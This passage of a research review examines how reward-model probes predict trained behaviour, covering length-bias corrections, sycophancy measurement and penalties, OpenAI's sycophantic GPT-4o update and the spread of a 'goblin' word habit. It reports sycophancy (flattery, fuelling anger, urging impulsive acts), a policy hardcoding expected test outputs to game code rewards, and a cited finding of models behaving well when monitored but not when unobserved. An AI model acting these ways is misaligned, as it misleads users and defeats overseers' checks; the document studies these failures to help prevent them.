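The correction reverses the effect of length within each prompt, although it appears to have worked because the pooled correlation between length and score falls from 0.96 to exactly zero. Within each prompt, the original score rises by half a point per 100 words, while the corrected score falls by 1.5 points per 100 words. Best-of-3 would have picked the longest answer to each prompt before the correction and picks the shortest afterwards.

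Most of the pooled slope came from the 9-point difference between the two prompts, which doesn't affect training because only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. A pooled correlation can therefore be large when training puts no pressure on length, or zero when the pressure is strong. ODIN's training loss measures correlation across a whole batch of prompts, so it could leave reward dependent on length among answers to the same prompt.

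### Two corrections re-tested

*Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested Huang, Qiu and colleagues' calibration along with a correction by Fein and colleagues. Fein and colleagues' method finds the direction in the reward model's final internal state that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes that direction before the model computes its score.

The researchers fitted both corrections on one set of AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on 512 others. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without the correction. The length-controlled win rates below compare the picks made with the correction to those made without it, so 50% means no change.

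| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
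| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but left all four newer reward models with negative correlations within prompts. After calibration, the selected answers were slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two, and the change for Skywork-Llama-8B could be due to chance. Removing the direction brought all five within-prompt correlations closer to zero and improved the answers for four of the five models.

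On 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, calibration had the opposite side effect. All five within-prompt correlations were positive afterwards, and those of the four newer models were larger in magnitude than before. The fitted curve must therefore have sloped mostly downwards for those four, probably because hard problems lead to long attempts that score badly. Subtracting a downward-sloping curve raises the reward of longer answers relative to shorter ones, even among attempts at the same problem.

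Average best-of-64 accuracy on these problems fell from 62.1% to 61.2% with calibration and rose to 62.8% with the direction removed. Most of that rise came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. AllenAI-Llama-8B with calibration had the largest drop, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Three of the researchers who ran the re-test also developed the method that performed better. That method learns from long and short answers to the same prompt, so it should do well on a within-prompt measure. The re-test also used only one strength for the calibration, although its developers let users adjust it. These points weaken the comparison between the two methods, but they don't affect the finding that a near-zero pooled correlation can hide a larger within-prompt one.

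The within-prompt correlation also doesn't measure answer quality. Calibration left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with the strongest negative correlation in the table, yet its selected answers improved. Removing the direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B brought its correlation almost to zero, but its win rate was the lowest in the table. The direction may have carried useful information as well as length. Length-controlled win rates can also shift when the length of the selected answers changes, so small differences between win rates are hard to interpret.

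Correcting for length can do the most harm when people want a long answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Bu and colleagues (2025) found that length balancing and two-output reward models reduced the correlation with length but lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

### When the probe predicts the policy

A strong preference for length that holds across prompts usually shows up in both the probe and the policy. The three ordinary reward models in Singhal and colleagues' experiments had within-prompt correlations with length of 0.55 to 0.72, and their policies' answers grew by 27% to 130%. DeBERTa also favoured length in every test. It was no better than chance at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was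 much longer. Neither re-test trained a policy on DeBERTa, but removing its length direction gave the largest improvement in best-of-64 on both sets of prompts.

The earlier breakdown of the on-policy gap explains why a policy's behaviour is easier to predict when the reward model has a strong preference. If the reward model strongly favours length alone, the policy's longer answers would have to be much worse in other ways to score lower than its shorter ones. In the newer reward models, padding lowers the score, so whether the policy's longer answers score higher depends on how much useful content they contain.

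If padding raises the score on several kinds of prompt, a developer should expect longer answers after training. If padding lowers the score, answers could still become longer or shorter, so the developer needs an on-policy probe that computes the correlation between score and length across the policy's own answers to each prompt. Averaging these correlations by task type as well as overall is also useful. AllenAI-Llama-8B's average was −0.06 on AlpacaEval and +0.03 on GSM8K, so training on it could shorten AlpacaEval answers and lengthen GSM8K answers. The next check is a short training run with a length limit well above the policy's usual answer length, so that any growth is visible.

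## Sycophancy: probe results beside trained behaviour

Measuring sycophancy takes more judgement than counting words, because agreeing with a user is often right. In one well-known study, a reward model usually preferred the truthful answer in a pair, yet some forms of sycophancy increased during training. Later work found that best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

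### Early evidence

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) showed that dialogue models tend to repeat users' views. In its tests, a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks a multiple-choice question on the same topic. In one example, a doctoral student says that private firms have too much influence on language-processing research and asks whether the model agrees. The score is the share of answers that match the user's opinion. These questions have no agreed answer, so a high score shows that a model adapts to its user, but not that it says anything false.

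Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested both policies and the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They measured three forms of sycophancy in policies:

- Answer sycophancy is a change in accuracy when the user hints at an answer to a factual question.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, such as naming the wrong poet for a famous poem.
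- Feedback sycophancy is commenting more favourably on a text when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.

The reward-model test used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. When the truthful answer was a bare correction, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic one. On the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

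The size of this change shows how much the result depends on the non-sycophantic answer in each pair. A bare correction lacks the detail of a persuasive sycophantic answer, so the 95% figure partly reflects a preference for detail. The sycophantic answers were also unusually strong, because the researchers sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

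More human labels might not fix the remaining errors. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred corrections that included explanations, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder.

### What rose and what fell

Sharma and colleagues then applied best-of-N, with N up to 32, to answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

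| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Fell | No rise reported |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose |
| Feedback | Rose | Rose |

For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" version of the same reward model by adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The original reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than this version did, even where best-of-N reduced sycophancy overall.

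The reward model preferred the truthful response in most pairs, yet feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose. The pairs tested agreement with misconceptions. Of the three forms of sycophancy, answer sycophancy is the closest to this, and best-of-N reduced it. The pair results were therefore a reasonable guide to agreement with misconceptions, but a poor one to sycophancy in general.

The preference data suggest a reason. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that, other things being equal, labellers favoured both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's views. On a factual question, these two preferences conflict when the user is wrong. Comments on a poem involve few facts that could contradict the user's opinion, so the preference for truth may do less to offset the preference for agreement. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

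Mimicry fell under best-of-N and rose during reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The two experiments used different starting policies and prompts, so the optimisation method may not explain the opposite results. They still give reason not to treat best-of-N as a substitute for a training run.

A further best-of-N experiment sampled up to 4,096 answers per misconception from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. About 25% of the time, all the samples were sycophantic, so even a selector that always preferred truthful answers would have returned a sycophantic one. When a truthful answer was available, the reward model therefore selected a sycophantic one about two thirds of the time. This is worse than its 45% error rate on single pairs, perhaps because a few truthful answers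 had to compete with thousands of sycophantic ones.

Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it. Their argument holds only if the policy also writes answers that aren't sycophantic.

### Reward gaps prompt by prompt

Shapira and colleagues tested more directly whether a reward model's scores predict sycophancy, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others challenges the model's previous answer with "Are you sure?"

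For each prompt, public reward models scored the 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers described earlier. The reward gap favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so size alone brought no clear improvement.

In the best-of-N test described earlier, which used another policy's ordinary answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the rest, as the covariance formula suggests. Developers can therefore predict the direction of change from a test of the reward model if they read the results prompt by prompt.

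An average over all prompts can hide this. Suppose agreeing answers score 1 point higher than correcting ones on 35% of prompts and 1 point lower on the other 65%. The average gap is −0.3. If the reference policy agrees with the user 30% of the time on every prompt, the exact solution gives these rates of agreement:

| 1/β | Prompts with a positive gap | Prompts with a negative gap | All prompts |
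|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 28% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 96% | 1% | 34% |

At 1/β = 1, the overall agreement rate has fallen slightly, while agreement has nearly doubled on a third of the prompts. Under stronger pressure, the overall rate rises above its starting value despite the negative average gap, and approaches 35%, the share of prompts with a positive gap. A policy that began by agreeing 60% of the time would fall towards the same 35%, so the direction of change depends on the starting rate as well as the gap.

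The instruction to agree told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so the test provides little evidence about hedged answers that partly correct the user. Differences in confidence or warmth may also account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap still predicted the direction of change in answers written without such instructions. Since the researchers fixed the numbers at 64 and 64, the test can't show how often a policy would agree on its own.

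The comparison also gives rates only for two groups of prompts, so it doesn't show how often the prediction was right for individual prompts. For the PPO-trained policy, the researchers reported only the overall rise in sycophancy, not separate results for prompts with positive and negative gaps. Not every user claim was false. In one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

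### From a judge's preferences to a trained policy

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) screened 3,602 values for ones that would lead a language-model judge to favour sycophantic answers, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps using paired grading instructions, one emphasising a value and the other suppressing it.

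Policies trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed values. Randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. The screening therefore predicted the direction of the effect in this one small model, but the effect was modest even though the researchers had looked for values likely to cause problems.

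### Adding a penalty to the reward

If a developer can detect sycophancy during training, the obvious remedy is to subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop it from increasing. Subtracting λ from every agreeing answer multiplies its weight by exp(−λ/β). With m₁ and m₀ as the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers before the penalty, the rate of agreement stays at its starting value if

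λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

No penalty is needed if m₁ ≤ m₀. The penalty gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy on that prompt.

The required penalty grows with optimisation pressure. In the earlier example where 5% of flawed answers score 5, it is 0.4 at 1/β = 0.5, 1.6 at 1/β = 1 and 3.0 at 1/β = 2. A penalty that works in a trial with weak optimisation could therefore fail in a full run with stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit errors in the method used to detect the agreement.

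Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a sycophancy penalty with best-of-N. They trained a small classifier on a reward model's internal activations, using about 400 labelled answers, and subtracted the classifier's weighted sycophancy score from the reward. They set the weight so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

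They tested this on feedback about 300 poems, using UltraRM as the reward model and OpenChat-3.5 as the policy. As N rose to 32, the original reward made feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem, while the penalised reward made it depend less. However, the classifier's training examples of non-sycophantic feedback were neutral in tone, so the penalty may have favoured bland comments in general. The researchers left the question of how much the penalty reduces overall performance for later work.

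In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, best-of-N sampling from OpenChat-3.5 with another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced feedback sycophancy even without a penalty. Yet Starling-LM, a policy that other researchers had trained from OpenChat-3.5 with Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. The comparison used only 100 poems, so the increase could be due to chance, but the trained policy showed no sign of the clear reduction seen under best-of-N.

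### A positive weight that nobody intended

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward whose parts a developer can read and change. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 grading criteria and used 89 of them. Three language models each ranked candidate answers according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted weights to the criteria so that the weighted sum of an answer's scores predicted each model's rankings.

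The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Reading the principles alone would not have revealed this difference. Each weight, much like a matched pair, measures the effect of sycophancy with the other criteria held fixed, so sycophantic answers may not score lower overall even when the weight is negative.

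To grade sycophancy, they removed the user's opinion from the prompt, sampled a new answer and checked whether the model's judgement had changed. This avoids penalising praise that the text deserves. They penalised shifts away from the user's opinion as well as towards it, so a policy couldn't gain by disagreeing for show.

For each penalty strength, the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set of candidates and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. They then asked the trained model to rate each text from 1 to 5, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. This also held for arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. The researchers attribute the remaining difference partly to grading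 errors.

This is better evidence than best-of-N alone, because the models' own behaviour changed. But unlike in reinforcement learning, the policy could not search for new answers that the grader would wrongly score highly.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) used reinforcement learning with a GRPO reward split into five terms, covering pressure resistance, use of the supplied context, consistency, agreement and factual correctness. Sycophancy fell on all their measures in five base models. It also fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the user suggests an answer, a kind of pressure absent from training.

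*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that neither filtering the data nor penalising individual answers helped against sycophancy in its experiments. Very few training examples looked sycophantic on their own, which suggests that the model learned sycophancy from a slight tendency across the whole dataset. Penalising the model's reliance on an internal direction associated with sycophancy prevented sycophancy from increasing.

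### Several behaviours under one name

In both *Linear Probe Penalties* and the Claude 2 experiments, the results depended on the form of sycophancy or the method of optimisation. Sycophancy covers behaviours that need different tests. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim) from sycophantic praise (such as "You are fantastic"). A model can show either one without the other. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most such praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work, so a test that looks only for praise of the user personally would miss much of it.

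Accepting the user's framing is another form of sycophancy. If someone asks how to make a partner apologise, an answer can offer careful advice without asking whether the partner did anything wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in preference datasets. The preferred answers were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. A reward model trained on such data could favour validation and still pass a probe that tests whether it rewards accepting the user's framing.

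The preference for agreement also depends on the claim and the dataset. For false claims about moral or personal matters, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

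The same training stage can move these behaviours in opposite directions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested open models before and after preference training. After training, Tülu 3 8B abandoned correct answers less often when the user objected (45.1%, down from 50.9%), but agreed with the user more often on the opinion tests from Perez and colleagues (92.0%, up from 84.8%). Across three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases.

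Even a fall in one of these rates can be hard to interpret. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's claim influences it and how confident it was in its first answer. Training can therefore make a model less likely to switch by raising its confidence, without reducing the influence of the user's claim.

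Replies can also be labelled sycophantic when they are only kind. *FIGS* (2026) found that *ELEPHANT*'s validation scorer flags replies that are correct and independent but begin by acknowledging the user's feelings. A developer who used those labels to compute a reward gap would partly be measuring whether the reward model scores warm replies higher.

### Testing feedback with two prompts

Feedback sycophancy is a difference in behaviour between two prompts, so a pair of answers to one prompt can't measure it. A developer needs a favourable and an unfavourable comment on the same text, scored once after the user claims to like the text and once after the user claims to dislike it. The quantity to compute is

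[r(like, favourable) − r(like, unfavourable)] − [r(dislike, favourable) − r(dislike, unfavourable)]

Each bracket compares answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero points cancel. A positive result means the reward model favours praise more when the user likes the text.

Training can increase feedback sycophancy even if the reward model scores the favourable comment lower in every pair. Suppose the favourable comment scores 0.2 points lower than the unfavourable one when the user likes the text, and 1.5 points lower when the user dislikes it. The difference between these gaps is −0.2 − (−1.5) = +1.3. If the reference policy writes each comment half of the time under both prompts, training with β = 1 reduces favourable comments to 45% for users who like the text and 18% for users who dislike it. Feedback sycophancy, the difference between these two rates, therefore rises from zero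 to 27 percentage points.

The same calculation works on the policy's own comments, using the mean scores of favourable and unfavourable comments under each prompt. The share of favourable comments under each prompt also shows how sycophantic the policy is before training.

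## When the flaw comes from outside the reward that was probed

A probe can describe a reward model correctly and still mispredict the policy's behaviour, because that reward model is only one influence on the policy. Developers often add several rewards together, training on one kind of prompt changes behaviour on others, and the policy has tendencies from before this training.

### A penalty outweighed by another reward

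In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

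A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) · primary reward + w · feedback reward

The primary reward scores sycophantic answers 1 point lower than other answers, and the feedback reward scores them 3 points higher. The combined gap is −(1 − w) + 3w, or 4w − 1. If the reference policy writes sycophantic answers 20% of the time and β = 0.5, the exact solution gives these results, assuming answers don't otherwise differ.

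| Weight of feedback, w | Gap, primary reward | Gap, combined reward | Sycophantic share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −1.0 | 3% |
| 10% | −1 | −0.6 | 7% |
| 25% | −1 | 0 | 20% |
| 40% | −1 | +0.6 | 45% |

Probing the primary reward gives the same reassuring result in every row. At a weight of 10%, the combined reward still penalises sycophancy, yet the policy trained on it is sycophantic twice as often as one trained on the primary reward alone. Users of the earlier model would notice an increase, even though training had reduced sycophancy from its starting level.

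Probing each reward separately can still miss the combined reward's preference for a flawed answer if the developer looks only at win rates. Suppose that on three pairs, one reward gives the flawed answer leads of −1, −1 and +3, and another gives it leads of −1, +3 and −1. Each reward prefers the clean answer in two of the three pairs. But their sum gives the flawed answer leads of −2, +2 and +2, so the combined reward prefers it in two of the three. The developer could have anticipated this from the mean leads, which add when the rewards are summed and are +0.33 for each reward. The simplest precaution is to probe the combined reward with the weights that training will use.

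In GRPO, adding a reward unrelated to a flaw can weaken the penalty on that flaw, because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If that standard deviation is 1, a 1-point gap in reward between flawed and clean answers becomes a gap of 1 in their advantages. Adding an unrelated reward with a standard deviation of 2 raises the group's standard deviation to about √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, which cuts the gap in advantages to 0.45. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, by contrast, an independent second reward doesn't change the share of flawed answers.

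In its published account, the company doesn't say which algorithm or weights it used, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the account includes no experiment that separates their effects.

Memory could have increased sycophancy independently of the rewards. OpenAI saw this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points across models. A profile of a different person made little difference. A reward-model probe can't reveal this effect if its prompts contain no such profiles.

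### Why tests on users didn't catch it

The company tested the updated GPT-4o before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user results. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

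Unlike an A/B probe, an A/B test on users gives two groups of people different policies and compares how they react. It can reveal the combined effect of all the rewards, but only on what it measures. Here the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal came from. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a more flattering policy does better in both training and testing.

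A/B tests on engagement can catch flaws that users dislike, but are less likely to expose flaws that users enjoy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model that Meta developed for its social apps. A reward model rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the A/B test, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had over-optimised against the reward model, and then aimed to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

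### The goblins

A reward can also change behaviour on prompts where it isn't applied. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language.

By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Still, a third of the mentions came from responses without this personality.

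The company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. The comparison was on-policy, so the higher scores may have come partly from the playful style around the words. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were or how often outputs with the words scored higher than those without.

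The company applied this reward only when the prompt requested the Nerdy personality. Mentions rose under that personality, but they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The exact solution would not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and leaves the policy unchanged wherever the reward has no effect. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update made for one prompt can change the answers to others.

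For example, suppose training multiplies the odds of mentioning a goblin by five on every prompt. A rate of 1% under the personality rises to 4.8%, and a rate of 0.02% elsewhere rises to 0.1%. The proportional increase is nearly the same, but 1,000 ordinary responses would contain only about one mention after training, so a small test without the personality could easily miss the increase.

Fine-tuning data can then carry the habit into later models. Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded habit more common in the policy's responses. Developers reuse some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns to imitate them, so it starts with a higher rate of the habit. The reward, if still in place, then has more instances to reinforce.

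GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". The model never had a Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 came from the examples and how much from the reward.

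### From code to conversation

Behaviour can also spread between very different tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit the reward on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test outputs directly into the code. Its sycophancy rate, measured by how often it abandoned correct answers when users disagreed, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

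Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the reward for these policies also included a bonus for evading a classifier that looked for exploits, which may have encouraged a more general form of deception. The reported comparison is with the starting policy, so it doesn't show whether training on honest code solutions would also have changed sycophancy.

Beigi and colleagues connect their result to a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which they say showed that a model that learns to exploit rewards in one domain can later behave well when monitored and pursue other aims when unobserved. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread from reward exploitation to wider misalignment in a simple open-source environment, averaging four or five training runs per setting. Training in environments that were harder to exploit reduced the misalignment. So did inoculation prompting, which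 tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. A probe for sycophancy or deception wouldn't reveal this risk in a reward used only for programming.

### Preference pairs that pass the test

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a model can become more sycophantic even when its preference data disfavour sycophancy. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data. They asked it exam questions, objected to its correct answers and counted how often it changed them. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterwards.

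The preference pairs contained no obvious cause of the sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn of conversation. In pairs where exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A test based on these pairs would therefore predict less sycophancy.

The difference came from the models that had written the responses. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. If p_C and p_R are the probabilities that these two models give to a response, the reward that best explains the labels is

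r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

This reward favours whatever the larger model is more likely to write than the smaller one. The policy learns to resemble the larger model and move away from the smaller one, even in conversations unlike those in the data.

Swapping the labels provides strong evidence for this explanation. Training on the pairs from these two models gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on the same responses with the labels reversed gave 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't help. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar sycophancy rates to write the two sides of the data.

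### A flaw that was already there

Sometimes the reward has little to do with the flaw. Compared with its comments when the user gave no opinion, Starling-LM commented more positively on a poem 70% of the time when the user claimed to like it and 7% of the time when the user claimed to dislike it. Its starting policy was almost as sycophantic in Papadatos and Freedman's comparison, so someone who tested only Starling-LM might blame too much of the flaw on its reward model.

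Yang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three open models with published checkpoints. On each of the study's three benchmarks, every model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Where preference training raised the score, the average increase was 4.2 points.

They also measured how strongly the training data activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. Fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples did, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that fine-tuning contributed more. Many fine-tuning examples come from other companies' models that have gone through preference training, so an earlier reward model may still be part of the cause.

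Some biases go back to pretraining, when a model learns from general text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned different pretrained models on each other's instruction data and found that the resulting models' cognitive biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the data. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) likewise found that later training changed the strength of stereotypes only modestly in three small models. But later stages can also add a good deal of bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that total measured bias rose from 35.8% after fine-tuning to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after further reinforcement learning.

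Training can leave an inherited flaw in place even when the reward penalises it. The penalty may be too weak, the training prompts may rarely bring out the flaw, or every sample may contain it, so that the penalty cancels out when samples are compared. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, even the policies whose judge suppressed agreeable values agreed inappropriately 36.9% of the time.

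### Comparing checkpoints

A developer can start looking for the source of a flaw by measuring it before and after every stage of training, using the same prompts and settings. The result can depend heavily on the measure. The table shows results for OLMo 3 7B, in percent, on three benchmarks from Yang and colleagues and, in the last row, on the test from Blank and colleagues.

| Measure | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
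|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers in mathematics and medicine | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy, such as excessive validation | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Abandons correct answers to exam questions | Not reported | 12 | 32 | About the same |

Social sycophancy increased most during fine-tuning, agreement with opinions increased most during the final reinforcement learning stage, and DPO produced the largest increase on exam questions. The first and last rows both count abandoned answers, but the first row's benchmark used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, while the exam test used a single objection. A developer should therefore use the measure closest to the behaviour that caused concern.

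Pretrained models are particularly hard to compare with later ones because they often don't answer conversationally. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* avoids part of this problem by reading the probabilities of the answer letters. With this method, pretrained models largely kept their answers after a plain objection, while every later checkpoint abandoned answers more often. But all the pretrained models already deferred to claims placed in the original question. The paper also measures how much a claim reduces the correct answer's lead, so that greater confidence isn't mistaken for resistance to the user.

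### Removing one reward at a time

Comparing checkpoints identifies the training stage where the flaw appeared, but that stage may combine several rewards and datasets. The next step is an ablation, which repeats the training with one component removed. To ablate rewards, the developer trains one policy on all the rewards and others that each omit a different one, all from the same checkpoint. As in other comparisons of trained policies, they should all reach the same KL distance, and each setup needs several seeds.

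Testing new rewards by adding them one at a time to the old combination can miss the problem. Suppose the primary reward has a gap of −1 against sycophancy, and two new rewards each have a gap of +0.7 in its favour. With either one added, the total is −0.3 and training still reduces sycophancy, but with both added, the total is +0.4 and sycophancy spreads. Removing either new reward from the full combination would reveal its contribution.

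Removing one reward can also mislead when either of two new rewards is enough to cause the flaw. If both have a gap of +1.5, removing one lowers the total from +2 to +0.5, and sycophancy still spreads. A developer should therefore test adding each new reward to the old combination as well as removing each from the new one. If the developer logs each reward separately, they can first check any combination without training, by reweighting the same sampled responses.

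Developers can run similar experiments on datasets. The label swap on OLMo 3's preference pairs changed which responses training favoured but not the responses themselves. To test for an inherited flaw, developers can train two different starting policies on the same reward. If the flaw differs between them as much after training as before, the starting policy is more likely to be the source.

### Watching prompts without the reward

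Throughout training, the developer should also measure the flaw on prompts where the suspected reward doesn't apply. In the goblin case, this meant tracking the words with and without the Nerdy instructions.

| Likely source | Before the run | With the suspected reward removed | On prompts without that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reward in the combination | Flaw less common | Rises less, or falls | Little change |
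| Spread from other prompts | Flaw less common | Rises less, or not at all | Rises as well |
| Starting policy | Flaw already common | Little change | Already common |

A flaw can have several sources at once, and removing a reward late may leave its effects in the fine-tuning data. *CharacterFlywheel* therefore tracks features such as length, emoji and stock phrases in both the training data and the model's outputs after each stage. It compares how often each feature appears in preferred and rejected responses, and in the samples developers keep for fine-tuning and those they discard. These comparisons could reveal a habit before the next model learns it, provided someone has included that habit among the tracked features.
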